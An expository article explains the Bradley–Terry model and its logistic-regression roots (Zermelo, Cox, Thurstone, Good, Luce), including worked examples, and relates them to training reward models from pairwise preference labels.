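# Logistic Regression and the Bradley–Terry Model for Preference Labels

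## How a choice between two answers becomes a probability

The Bradley–Terry model assigns a number to each item and uses the difference between two items' numbers to calculate the probability that a judge will choose one over the other. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Statisticians have since applied it to journal citations, wine tastings and college sports. It is now also a standard tool for training language models, where the items are usually two answers to the same prompt and each preference label records which one a judge chose.

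Developers use preference labels to train a reward model, r(x,y), which scores answer y for prompt x. They then use those scores to train the policy, π, the model that produces the answers. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this two-stage approach as standard.

Judges could instead give each answer a mark out of ten. According to Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, earlier work on language models mostly avoided numerical marks for fear that they would be noisy, that judges would use the scale differently and that marking would tire them. Bradley, who came to the subject through taste tests, had similar reasons decades earlier for using comparisons. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) recommends them for cases where "no natural measuring scale is available". Comparisons have weaknesses too. People make them under instructions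 and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

Suppose twenty judges read a prompt and two answers to it, A and B, and fifteen choose A. For now, we can treat that share, 0.75, as the probability that a judge chooses A, although twenty choices give only a rough estimate.

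The odds for a probability p are p/(1−p). For p = 0.75, the odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, or 3 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds, which here is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Log-odds are convenient because they can take any value, positive or negative, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Even odds give log-odds of 0, and swapping the two answers flips the sign, turning 1.10 into −1.10.

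The logistic function goes the other way, from log-odds z back to a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

In the Bradley–Terry model, z is the difference between the two answers' scores. If z is 1.10, the higher-scoring answer is preferred with probability σ(1.10) = 0.75.

| Score difference | Odds for the higher-scored answer | Probability that a judge chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
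| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 98.2% |

Each extra unit of score difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but it adds less to the probability as the difference grows. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 10.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Give each item i a positive strength, w_i. The model sets the probability that a judge chooses i over j to

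P(i over j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, this is 3/4, and the odds are simply the ratio of the strengths. (Bradley, like Hamilton and colleagues, writes π for strength. The letter w leaves π free for the policy.)

The other form of the model uses scores. An item's score, s_i, is the logarithm of its strength, so that w_i = exp(s_i). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by w_i gives

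P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))) = σ(s_i − s_j)

The two forms are the same model, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives both. The log-odds that i is preferred to j are s_i − s_j, which is how Agresti (1992) writes the model. For a reward model, the score of an answer is r(x,y), so the probability that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)). The logistic curve is a choice, since other S-shaped curves could also turn a difference in scores into a probability.

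With only two answers, the Bradley–Terry model assumes almost nothing, because some score difference exactly reproduces any share of judges choosing A except 0% or 100%. With three or more answers, its assumptions restrict the probabilities. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and without a model each pair could have its own probability. Bradley–Terry must produce all 45 probabilities from ten scores, only nine of which are free.

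### Why only differences count

The tenth score is not a free parameter because adding the same constant c to every score leaves every probability unchanged: (s_i + c) − (s_j + c) = s_i − s_j. In terms of strengths, adding c multiplies every w by exp(c), which cancels from the fraction.

Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5, which correspond to scores of 1.10, 0 and −0.69. Judges choose A over B with probability 0.75, B over C with probability 0.67 and A over C with probability 0.86. Adding 5 to each score, which gives 6.10, 5 and 4.31, leaves all three probabilities the same. An analyst therefore needs a convention to get a unique set of numbers, such as setting one item's score to zero. Bradley makes the strengths add up to 1, which turns 3, 1 and 0.5 into 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11.

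A score on its own is therefore not a probability. A reward of 2.3 does not mean that an answer is good, correct, or likely to win until there is another answer to compare it with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a developer who wants to use a reward as a measure of confidence, for instance to decide whether an answer is safe to show, needs a further step to convert rewards into probabilities.

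When judges only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant in a reward model can differ from prompt to prompt, and r(x,y) + c(x) predicts every label exactly as well as r(x,y) does. The labels therefore give no direct evidence that an answer with reward 3 to one prompt is better than an answer with reward 1 to another. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the same point about kinds of task, such as writing poems and writing code. If no comparison pairs a poem with a program, the data give no basis for comparing their scores. A trained network will still output both scores, and they may look comparable, but any common baseline comes from the network and its training rather than from the judges.

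### What the unit measures

Multiplying every score by a constant, unlike adding one, changes the predictions. Doubling the scores, for example, raises the gap between A and B from 1.10 to 2.20 and the predicted share for A from 75% to 90%. The scale therefore has no natural zero, but it does have a unit, which is set by how reliably judges choose. A large difference means that nearly everyone picks the same answer, though that answer may not be much better in any way that matters to the person who asked.

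Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with two pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair differ only in an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Judges would choose the better answer close to 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements about the same large score difference. This becomes a problem when training has to trade off performance on one prompt against another. In their example, one language model wins on two prompts out of three, with improvements worth 0.2 each, and another wins on the remaining prompt with an improvement worth 100. Counting wins favours the first model, even though the second model's improvement is worth far more.

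They also tried to measure the gap. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, across more than 25,000 prompts with paired answers. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56% lower than a model trained on the choices alone. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of number it had to predict, so the figure probably overstates how much information is lost by recording only choices, though the spelling example does not depend on this figure.

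A small score difference, which corresponds to a nearly 50–50 split, may mean that two answers are about equally good or that they are hard to compare. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives the example of health insurance plans that differ in monthly cost, doctors and covered services. A buyer may choose almost at random even when one plan is clearly better for them, and the loss from a wrong choice can be much larger than the small score difference suggests.

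Large differences in score are hard to estimate precisely from preference labels. If the true difference is 4, twenty judges will all choose the same answer about 70% of the time. If it is 8, they will nearly always do so, so a unanimous result does little to distinguish the two.

### Three readings of "75% choose A"

The formula gives a probability without specifying where the variation comes from. A single judge might waver, choosing A three times out of four if asked repeatedly. Or judges might differ, with three quarters always choosing A and the rest always choosing B. Si points out that a share pooled from many people fits either explanation. A third possibility is that the data leave out something that would settle each choice, such as the instructions a judge was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing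 facts "hidden context", a term they also apply to wavering and differing judges. If twenty judges each choose once, we can't tell from their choices which explanation is right.

### The likelihood of the labels

Most pairs don't have twenty labels. Whitfill and Slocum observe that real preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for each pair of answers, so we can't calculate odds from the share of labels favoring each answer. We instead have to connect the scores to the data through the likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data, viewed as a function of the model's parameters. Here the parameters are the scores.

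For a single label the likelihood is just the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the judge made. If the judge chose i over j, it is σ(s_i − s_j). If the judge chose j, it is 1 − σ(s_i − s_j), which equals σ(s_j − s_i). Either way,

likelihood of one label = σ(score of the chosen item − score of the rejected item)

For several independent labels, the likelihood is the product of these terms, one for each label. For the twenty judges it is p¹⁵(1−p)⁵, where p = σ(s_A − s_B). This is the probability of one exact sequence of twenty choices, so it is tiny for every p, and only comparisons between likelihoods matter. It peaks at about 13 in a million when p = 0.75, a score difference of 1.10. It is about 1 in a million at p = 0.5 and about 2 in a million at p = 0.9. At p = 0.6 it is still 4.8 in a million, less than a factor of three below the peak, so fifteen choices out of twenty are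 quite compatible with a much weaker preference. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum.

The same rule covers labels on different pairs. With the earlier strengths of 3, 1 and 0.5, suppose one judge chooses A over B, another B over C and a third A over C. The likelihood is 3/4 × 2/3 × 6/7, or about 0.43. If the third judge chooses C over A instead, the labels form a cycle and the likelihood drops to 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7, or about 0.07. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitive preferences among the model's assumptions. This is true of the probabilities, because if A is favoured over B, and B over C, then A must be favoured over C. Individual labels can still occasionally form a cycle without contradicting the model.

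That guide also lists the assumption that pairs are independent, with no effects of particular annotators, and notes that real data often violate the assumptions. The product rule depends on independence. If one judge supplies five of the labels and always picks the longer answer, those labels carry less information about the scores than five labels from separate judges would, but the product gives them the same weight.

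Written this way, the model is also a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of a binary outcome are a weighted sum of known variables. Each item has a variable that equals 1 when the item comes first in the pair, −1 when it comes second and 0 when it is absent. When A is compared with B, the variables for A, B and an absent item C are 1, −1 and 0. Their sum, weighted by the scores, is s_A − s_B, which is the log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, notes the same equivalence. An analyst can therefore fit scores to preference labels with the general method for binary outcomes that D. R. Cox systematised in 1958.

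## Cox's regression analysis of binary sequences

### The logistic curve before Cox

Cox often gets the credit for logistic regression as a whole. After his death in 2022, AAPSS, a US academy for the social sciences, said he had developed it. Parts of the method are older than his work, and the logistic curve is more than a century older.

According to Cramer's *The origins and development of the logit model* (2003), the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the curve in 1838 to describe population growth and named it the logistic in 1845. He assumed that a population grows in proportion to both its current size and the room left below an upper limit. If P is the population as a share of that limit, its growth rate is βP(1−P), and the solution is P = σ(α + βt), where t is time. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same function, σ, to a difference between scores. The curve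 did poorly as a forecasting tool. Verhulst first estimated Belgium's upper limit at 6.6 million people, but the country had 10.2 million when Cramer wrote. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University rediscovered the curve in 1920, and the British statistician Udny Yule revived Verhulst's name for it in 1925.

Statisticians began to use the logistic curve for yes-or-no outcomes in the 1940s in bio-assay, where researchers measure the potency of a substance such as an insecticide by the share of organisms that each dose kills. The usual method was the probit, which assumes that each organism has its own tolerance and that tolerances follow a normal distribution. Wilson and Worcester used the logistic curve instead in 1943. Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic followed in 1944, coined the word "logit" by analogy with "probit", and promoted the method for decades. The two curves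 are almost indistinguishable, so the dispute was largely about interpretation. Berkson's critics objected that the logit was not based on a natural distribution of tolerances. Cramer finds it surprising that this mattered so much, and adds that nobody at the time, including Berkson, seems to have recognised how powerful the logistic curve's algebra was.

In *A Conversation with Sir David Cox* (1994), Reid asked Cox what had been available before his 1958 paper. Cox replied that he was "very unclear about the history" and that the first logistic regression was quite possibly Jerome Cornfield's, on the Framingham study of heart disease, a few years earlier. He had met Cornfield but, 35 years after the paper, couldn't remember whether Cornfield had influenced him. Cramer dates Cornfield's work on odds in epidemiology to the early 1950s, which is consistent with Cox's recollection, though comparing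 the odds in two groups is not yet a regression.

Cox joined Birkbeck College, London, in 1956, where the experimental psychologists were very concerned about how to analyse binary data. As he remembered it, most analysts used a chi-squared statistic to compare observed frequencies with fitted ones, and David Finney's work on probits was the main alternative. Cox told Reid that he wanted "a systematic framework for analysing binary data" somewhat like least squares, the standard way of fitting a weighted sum of variables to numerical measurements.

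### Trials whose chances vary

In *The regression analysis of binary sequences*, Cox (1958) considers a series of 0s and 1s in which the chance of a 1 may change from trial to trial. He first deals with explanatory variables whose values are known in advance, such as a dose or the trial number. He then considers variables that are functions of the sequence itself, such as whether the previous trial gave a 1.

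For trial i, y_i is the outcome, θ_i is the probability that y_i = 1, and x_i is the value of the variable. Ordinary least squares would set θ_i = α + βx_i. Suppose six trials have x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the first three give 0 and the last three give 1. The least-squares line then gives a probability of −0.14 at x = 0 and 1.14 at x = 5.

Straight lines are not always a bad choice for probabilities. Cox later returned to them with two colleagues, and Battey, Cox and Jackson, in *On the linear in probability model for binary data*, note that they sometimes allow a more direct interpretation of the coefficients. Logistic regression avoids the impossible values by making the log-odds a straight line instead:

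ln(θ_i / (1−θ_i)) = α + βx_i, or equivalently θ_i = σ(α + βx_i)

Each extra unit of x multiplies the odds of a 1 by exp(β). With several variables, the right-hand side becomes a weighted sum with one coefficient β_j for each variable x_ij.

The probit also keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, so this requirement alone does not single out the logistic curve.

### Deriving the curve from sufficient statistics

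Battey and Reid (2022), in their *Obituary* of Cox, identify his choice of sufficient statistics as a key step. A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if, under the model, the rest of the data add no information about that parameter once we know the statistic's value. For the twenty judges who chose between A and B, the number who chose A is sufficient for p, because the likelihood of their choices, p¹⁵(1−p)⁵, is the same whatever order the choices came in.

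Battey's talk *D. R. Cox* (2022) reconstructs Cox's argument differently from the original paper. It starts from linear regression with normally distributed errors, where the outcomes provide information about the coefficients through the sums Σ x_ij y_i, one for each variable j. Here y_i is the outcome of trial i, and x_ij is the value of variable j on that trial. An unknown error variance requires one more statistic, but binary data have no separate error variance. Battey then looks for the probability function that makes the same sums sufficient when the outcomes are binary.

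The likelihood of a binary sequence is a product with one factor for each trial, θ_i if the outcome is 1 and 1−θ_i if it is 0. We can rearrange it as

likelihood = Π(1−θ_i) × exp( Σ y_i ln(θ_i / (1−θ_i)) )

The first part contains no outcomes. They enter only through the sum in the exponent, where each y_i multiplies the log-odds of its trial.

Now set the log-odds equal to z_i = Σ β_j x_ij, a weighted sum of the variables. The exponent becomes

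Σ y_i z_i = Σ β_j (Σ x_ij y_i)

where the outer sum on the right runs over the variables and the inner one over the trials. The outcomes now appear only inside the sums Σ x_ij y_i, so those sums are sufficient.

Log-odds of z_i correspond to a probability of σ(z_i), so the logistic function has the property that Battey was looking for.

Other S-shaped curves lack this property. In the series with x running from 0 to 5, a sequence with 1s only at x = 0 and x = 3 and another with 1s only at x = 1 and x = 2 both contain two 1s, and in each the values of x on those trials add up to 3. Under the logistic model, the two sequences are equally probable for any α and β. Under a probit model with α = −1, the first is about 1.5 times as probable as the second when β = 1, but they are equally probable when β = 0. So under the probit model, the two sums leave out some of the information about β.

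Battey gives several reasons for wanting simple sums. The sums allow an exact analysis that eliminates unwanted coefficients, bring binary and numerical data under one theory, and give a well-known test by R. A. Fisher as a special case. These are good reasons for an analyst to prefer the logistic curve, but not evidence that the responses of insects, patients or judges follow it.

### The exact conditional test

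Suppose we want to know whether the chance of a 1 rises with x in the earlier six trials, where the last three gave 1s. Of the two unknown coefficients, α and β, only β matters for this question. The sufficient statistics are the number of 1s, which is 3, and the sum of x over the trials with a 1, which is s = 3 + 4 + 5 = 12.

Cox's method compares the data only with other sequences that have the same number of 1s. The probability of any sequence with three 1s is exp(3α + βs) divided by a quantity that is the same for all of them. Dividing by the total probability of all such sequences cancels both that quantity and exp(3α), which leaves

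P(sequence, given three 1s) = exp(βs) / Σ exp(βs′)

where the sum runs over every way of placing three 1s in six trials and s′ is the value of s for each. The unknown α has gone. There are 20 such arrangements:

| Sum of x over the three 1s | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrangements | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

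If x makes no difference, β is 0 and all 20 arrangements of the three 1s are equally likely. Only one has x values that sum to 12 over the 1s, the highest possible total, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. This is the smallest p-value possible with three 1s in these six trials. If the 1s had fallen at x = 2, 4 and 5, the p-value would have been 0.10.

The same formula gives exact confidence limits, because we can evaluate it at any β. The observed arrangement has a probability of 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0, so the one-sided 95% lower limit for β is exactly 0. There is no upper limit, since raising β always makes this arrangement more probable. When there are several variables, the analyst studies one coefficient by conditioning on the sums for all the other variables, which removes their coefficients.

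The whole analysis depends on treating the number of 1s as given. Cox's justification, as he explained it to Reid, was that this part of the data is uninformative about the coefficient of interest. A total of three is expected if α = 0 and β = 0, but also if α = −5 and β = 2. Reid still did not see why he was so sure that the total held no information, and Cox answered, "Well, I'm not sure." The example gives the doubt some support, because three 1s have a probability of 0.31 in the first case and 0.56 in the second, which is 1.8 times as high. Given the total, however, the observed arrangement of the 1s is 17 times as probable in the second case, so conditioning on the total loses little information about β here.

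When x takes only the values 0 and 1, Cox's test is the exact test that Fisher published in 1935 for a two-by-two table. Statisticians had been arguing about that test for more than twenty years when Cox wrote. George Barnard proposed a rival in 1945, claiming it was more powerful, and later withdrew it. According to Battey, many people still do not accept Fisher's side of the argument.

Conditioning also helps with variables that depend on the sequence. Suppose x_i is the previous outcome, y_{i−1}, so a positive β means that a 1 is more likely after another 1. The relevant sum is now the number of 1s that directly follow a 1, which is 2 for the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If there is no dependence, the 20 arrangements are again equally likely. Four of them keep the three 1s together, so the p-value is 4/20 = 0.20. These six results are stronger evidence of a trend than of carry-over from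 one trial to the next, although either could produce them. The same ambiguity can arise when one judge labels many pairs in a sitting.

### Why maximum likelihood took over

Analysts now rarely use Cox's exact test, and Battey gives two reasons. First, the counting was hard with the computers of the 1950s. Six trials with three 1s have 20 possible arrangements, but sixty trials with thirty 1s have about 10¹⁷. Second, many statisticians came to apply the theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson rigidly, whereas Cox's case for conditioning came from Fisher's approach. The test also has trouble with finely graded variables. When the analyst has to match the sums for several of them, the observed arrangement may be the only one that qualifies, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

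The alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. Fisher had published a method for computing these estimates in 1925, and Battey is confident that Cox knew of it in 1958 and deliberately left it out. Maximum likelihood became the standard approach after 1972, when John Nelder and Robert Wedderburn introduced generalized linear models and used it to fit them. Their framework allows other curves and other kinds of outcome, but loses the simple sufficient statistics.

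Software also helped the logit spread. Cramer thinks the statistics package BMDP was probably the first commercial program to offer maximum likelihood estimation for individual binary outcomes, in 1977. He also counted articles in leading statistical journals. In 1955–59, 23 articles contained the word "logit" and 53 contained "probit". By 1990–94, the figures were 311 and 127.

Maximum likelihood estimation in logistic regression still uses Cox's sums, choosing the coefficients at which the expected value of each Σ x_ij y_i equals its observed value. The method can fail in small samples, as it does with the six trials. Every trial with x ≤ 2 gave 0 and every trial with x ≥ 3 gave 1, so the likelihood keeps rising as β grows and there is no finite estimate. The exact test still gives a p-value of 0.05.

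### Matched pairs

Maximum likelihood has a more serious weakness when the number of parameters grows with the amount of data. Cox's second 1958 paper on binary regression, *Two further applications of a model for binary regression*, deals with such a case. Battey (2024), in *D. R. Cox*, describes it as the logistic analysis of matched comparisons.

Suppose researchers pair up patients of similar age and health and treat one member of each pair. Some pairs have better prospects than others, so pair k gets its own constant, α_k. The log-odds of recovery are α_k + β for the treated patient and α_k for the untreated one. There are then four possible results for each pair, and in two of them exactly one patient recovers:

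P(only the treated patient recovers) = exp(α_k + β) / D_k

P(only the untreated patient recovers) = exp(α_k) / D_k

Here D_k = (1 + exp(α_k + β))(1 + exp(α_k)) in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is exp(β). Given that exactly one member of the pair recovers, the probability that it is the treated one is therefore exp(β)/(1 + exp(β)) = σ(β). The pair's constant α_k has cancelled, so it doesn't matter how much the pairs differ from one another.

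For example, in 100 pairs of one treated and one untreated patient, both might recover in 40 pairs, neither in 30, only the treated patient in 20 and only the untreated patient in 10. The analysis excludes the 70 pairs in which both patients had the same outcome. In the other 30, the odds that the treated patient is the one who recovers are 20 to 10, so the estimate of exp(β) is 2 and that of β is about 0.69. If treatment had no effect, the chance of the treated patient being the one who recovers in 20 or more of these 30 pairs would be 0.049.

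Ordinary maximum likelihood gives the wrong answer if we use it to estimate all 100 constants along with β. In each pair with a single recovery, the best-fitting constant is −β/2, so the fitted probability for the treated patient is σ(β/2) rather than σ(β). Setting this equal to 20/30 gives β = 1.39, exactly twice the conditional estimate, and an odds ratio of 4 instead of 2. Adding more pairs does not correct the error, because each new pair adds another constant to estimate. Conditioning is clearly the better method here, whether or not one prefers it for a single sequence of trials.

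McCullagh (1977), in *Logistic model for paired comparisons with ordered categorical data*, refers to "Cox's (1958) model for binary paired comparisons". The phrase is easy to misread because each member of Cox's pairs has its own outcome, and both can succeed, whereas a judge comparing two answers produces a single outcome for the pair.

### Two answers to one prompt

The two situations are nevertheless closely related. A judge might mark each answer separately as acceptable or not, with the log-odds of "acceptable" equal to c(x) + s, where c(x) depends on the prompt and s on the answer. An easy prompt has a high c(x), so most answers to it pass.

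Suppose one answer has s = 1 and the other has s = 0. On an easy prompt with c(x) = 2, they pass with probabilities 0.95 and 0.88. On a hard prompt with c(x) = −2, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.12. On both prompts, when exactly one answer passes, it is the better one with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of 1. The survey by Hamilton and colleagues includes essentially this derivation, starting from the Rasch model, which educational testers use to relate a person's chance of answering a question correctly to that person's ability and the question's difficulty.

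When a judge gives a preference label, they compare two answers to the same prompt directly, and the prompt's constant cancels from the difference in rewards in the same way. A developer can therefore learn which answers are better without knowing how hard each prompt is. If the developer instead collected separate marks on two answers per prompt, and fitted a free constant for every prompt by ordinary maximum likelihood, they would estimate every score difference at twice its true size, as in the medical example.

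The analogy is incomplete because Cox's analysis discards pairs in which both members succeed or both fail, while a judge who has to pick one of two answers produces a label even when both are fine or both are useless. On the easy prompt above, exactly one answer passes only 16% of the time, so the matched-pairs argument wouldn't cover most forced choices. To use the Bradley–Terry formula for those labels, we have to assume that it holds for them too.

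### A comparison as a row of a regression

The coding of items as 1, −1 and 0 turns any set of comparisons into data for Cox's regression. Suppose judges make three comparisons among answers A, B and C, and let y equal 1 if the judge chooses the answer shown first:

| Shown first | Shown second | Variable for A | Variable for B | Variable for C | Chosen | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | +1 | −1 | 0 | A | 1 |
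| B | C | 0 | +1 | −1 | C | 0 |
| C | A | −1 | 0 | +1 | A | 0 |

The coefficients of this regression are the answers' scores. Each row of the design matrix adds up to zero, so one column is redundant. Dropping a column sets the corresponding answer's score to zero.

The regression has no intercept, the constant α that appeared in Cox's trials. Without one, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the order in which we write them makes no difference, because swapping them reverses the signs in the row and turns y into 1−y. An intercept would add a constant to the log-odds that the first answer is chosen. This is useful if judges tend to favour the first answer they see, but harmful if the file lists the chosen answer first in every row, as preference datasets often do. Then y is always 1, and a large enough intercept predicts every label almost perfectly without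 any information about the answers.

*Bradley-Terry Models in R* (Firth, 2005) describes software that sets up such regressions and fits them by maximum likelihood. One example treats a citation from one statistics journal to another as a win for the cited journal. With *Biometrika*'s score set to zero, the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* has a score of −0.48. The model therefore predicts that *Biometrika* receives 62% of the citations between the two, and it actually received 498 of 818, or 61%. Firth warns that citations within one article are hardly independent, so the reported precision is probably too high. In a baseball example, the software adds a variable equal to +1 when the first team in the row plays at home and −1 when the second does. Its coefficient of 0.30 means that playing at home multiplies a team's odds of winning by 1.35. The same kind of variable could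 measure the advantage of appearing first on a judge's screen.

Treating the model as a regression also lets us predict scores from known features of the items. Firth tries this with the four journals, using only their country of origin. The British journals score 1.27 higher than the American ones, but the fit is very poor, with the deviance, a measure of misfit, rising from 4.3 to 1,139. A reward model also predicts scores from features, but a neural network computes those features from the text.

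Bradley and Terry published their model six years before Cox's 1958 paper. Cox mentions "a considerable amount of earlier work" in his summary but does not name them there. The paper is a source for the regression framework, not for the model of paired choices.

The sufficiency argument has a counterpart for paired choices, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to Bühlmann and Huber in 1963. In the table of three comparisons, A's sum of x times y is 1, which equals its two wins minus the one time it appeared second. The number of times an item appears second does not depend on anyone's choice, so the sums in Cox's regression are equivalent to the items' win totals. Bühlmann and Huber argued in the opposite direction, from the requirement that the win totals be sufficient to the Bradley–Terry model.

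## Choosing the logistic form for paired choices

Bühlmann and Huber's argument from win totals is one of more than twenty routes to the Bradley–Terry model that Hamilton and colleagues collect. The people who introduced the model used none of them. They needed a way to turn the difference between two items into a probability, and the logistic curve was only one candidate. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the general form as

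P(i over j) = F(s_i − s_j)

where F can be any S-shaped curve that treats the two items symmetrically. The logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model. The cumulative normal curve gives a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927.

### Sensations, chess players and roast pork

Thurstone wanted to measure things that may have no physical scale. His examples in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* include shades of grey, lifted weights, handwriting specimens and children's drawings. He started from the fact that one observer, shown the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always choose the same one. The impression a specimen makes must therefore fluctuate around some typical value, and the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. Write S for the typical value, σ for the spread of the fluctuations and r for the correlation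 between the two impressions within one judgement. Thurstone's law is then

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the observed share of choices for item 1. In the simplest version, Case V, every item has the same spread and r is zero. If 75% of choices go to A over B, x is 0.67 and the two items lie 0.95 spreads apart.

Such a comparison has no right answer. Another of Thurstone's papers, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, points out that the proportions in the law are not proportions of correct judgements. The same holds for most preference labels.

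Thurstone acknowledged that the normal curve was provisional. Nobody could observe the impressions directly, so he used the curve to define the scale and suggested that others try different distributions, such as the triangular. He thought that showing that one distribution fitted best would be perhaps the most fundamental discovery yet made in psychological measurement. Without such evidence, he kept the normal curve because it agreed closely with the data.

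Zermelo wanted to rank chess players who had not all met the same opponents. *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory*, the English translation of his paper, opens with tournaments in which everyone plays everyone else equally often, where counting wins is enough. With an uneven schedule, a player can collect wins against weak opposition. According to Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo simply asserted the formula w_i/(w_i + w_j) for the probability that player i beats player j, and looked for the strengths that made the observed results most probable. He applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. Statisticians mostly overlooked the paper, and Glickman found no citation in their literature on paired comparisons before 1955. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, are based on the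 same model.

Bradley and Terry came to the model from food research. Bradley was working under a contract with the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics when he spoke on *Some Statistical Methods in Taste & Quality Evaluation* in 1952. In an experimental design, an incomplete block is a group of items judged together that leaves some items out. Tasters tire quickly, so small blocks suit them, and the smallest useful block is a pair. In one of Bradley and Terry's examples, two tasters compared roasts from pigs raised on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. With only two items, the two choice probabilities can serve as measures of worth. Extending the model to many items meant assuming that the same ratio would hold for each pair, a step Bradley later called "a heuristic extension".

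### The odds product rule

I. J. Good gave a proper argument in 1955, also in a paper about chess. He began with a mild requirement. If player B is more likely to beat C than to beat D, then player A should be too. Plenty of curves satisfy that. Good's proposal for enforcing it was much stricter:

odds(A over B) × odds(B over C) = odds(A over C)

If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, the logistic form requires odds of 3 × 2 = 6 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.857. A true share of 0.80 or 0.90 for A over C would violate this rule, even though either figure would rank the three items in the same order.

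The Bradley–Terry model follows in a few lines. Pick any item R as a reference, and let w_i be the odds of i over R. The odds of R over j are then 1/w_j, so the product rule gives

odds(i over j) = w_i × (1/w_j) = w_i/w_j

and the probability is w_i/(w_i + w_j). With C as the reference, the strengths in the example are 6, 2 and 1. The argument also runs backwards, because the middle item's strength cancels from any product of two such ratios. The rule and the model are therefore the same assumption in different notation.

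Another way to put the rule is that the two possible cycles among three items are equally likely. In the example, the chance that judges choose A over B, B over C and C over A is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7, or 1/14. The chance of the reverse cycle is 1/4 × 1/3 × 6/7, which is also 1/14.

Thomas Jech offered a justification in 1983. Suppose A and C never meet, but both play B. We credit A with a win over C if A beats B and B beats C, credit C if both results go the other way, and credit neither otherwise. With the same odds, A is credited with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 and C with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, a ratio of 6 to 1. Jech considered this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The justification depends on the assumption that a direct meeting of A and C would have the same odds as this indirect comparison.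 That assumption can fail if A and C differ in a way that doesn't matter when either plays B.

### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce considered choices from menus of any size. His 1959 axiom relates the choices from a full menu T to those from a smaller menu S that contains some of the same items:

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / Σ P(k from T)

where the sum runs over the items k in S. Removing an option, in other words, scales up the chances of the remaining options in proportion. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 give choice probabilities of 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 from a menu of three. Without C, A's probability becomes 6/8, or 0.75, and its odds over B are still 3 to 1. A menu of two always gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

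Luce imagined a person who narrows the options in stages. He argued that how the options are grouped at the intermediate stage should not affect the outcome of simple decisions, but accepted that it probably would for complex ones.

Most of the axiom concerns larger menus, which judges never see when they compare answers two at a time. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) explains that the choice axiom characterises Luce's rule when data cover every possible menu, and the product rule does so when the data consist of pairs. For preference labels, Luce's axiom therefore adds nothing testable to Good's rule. It does add predictions about larger menus, and critics attacked those predictions.

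### Noisy utilities with Gumbel errors

We can also reach the logistic curve from Thurstone's own picture by changing the noise. Let the utility of item i at the moment of choice be U_i = s_i + ε_i, and suppose that the judge picks the item with the higher utility. Instead of a normal distribution, give each error an independent Gumbel distribution, for which

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. To find the choice probability, define T_i = exp(−U_i), so that the highest utility corresponds to the smallest T. A short calculation gives P(T_i > t) = exp(−w_i t), which is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at a constant rate w_i. The judge chooses i if i's alarm goes off first:

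P(i over j) = ∫₀^∞ w_i exp(−w_i t) exp(−w_j t) dt = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

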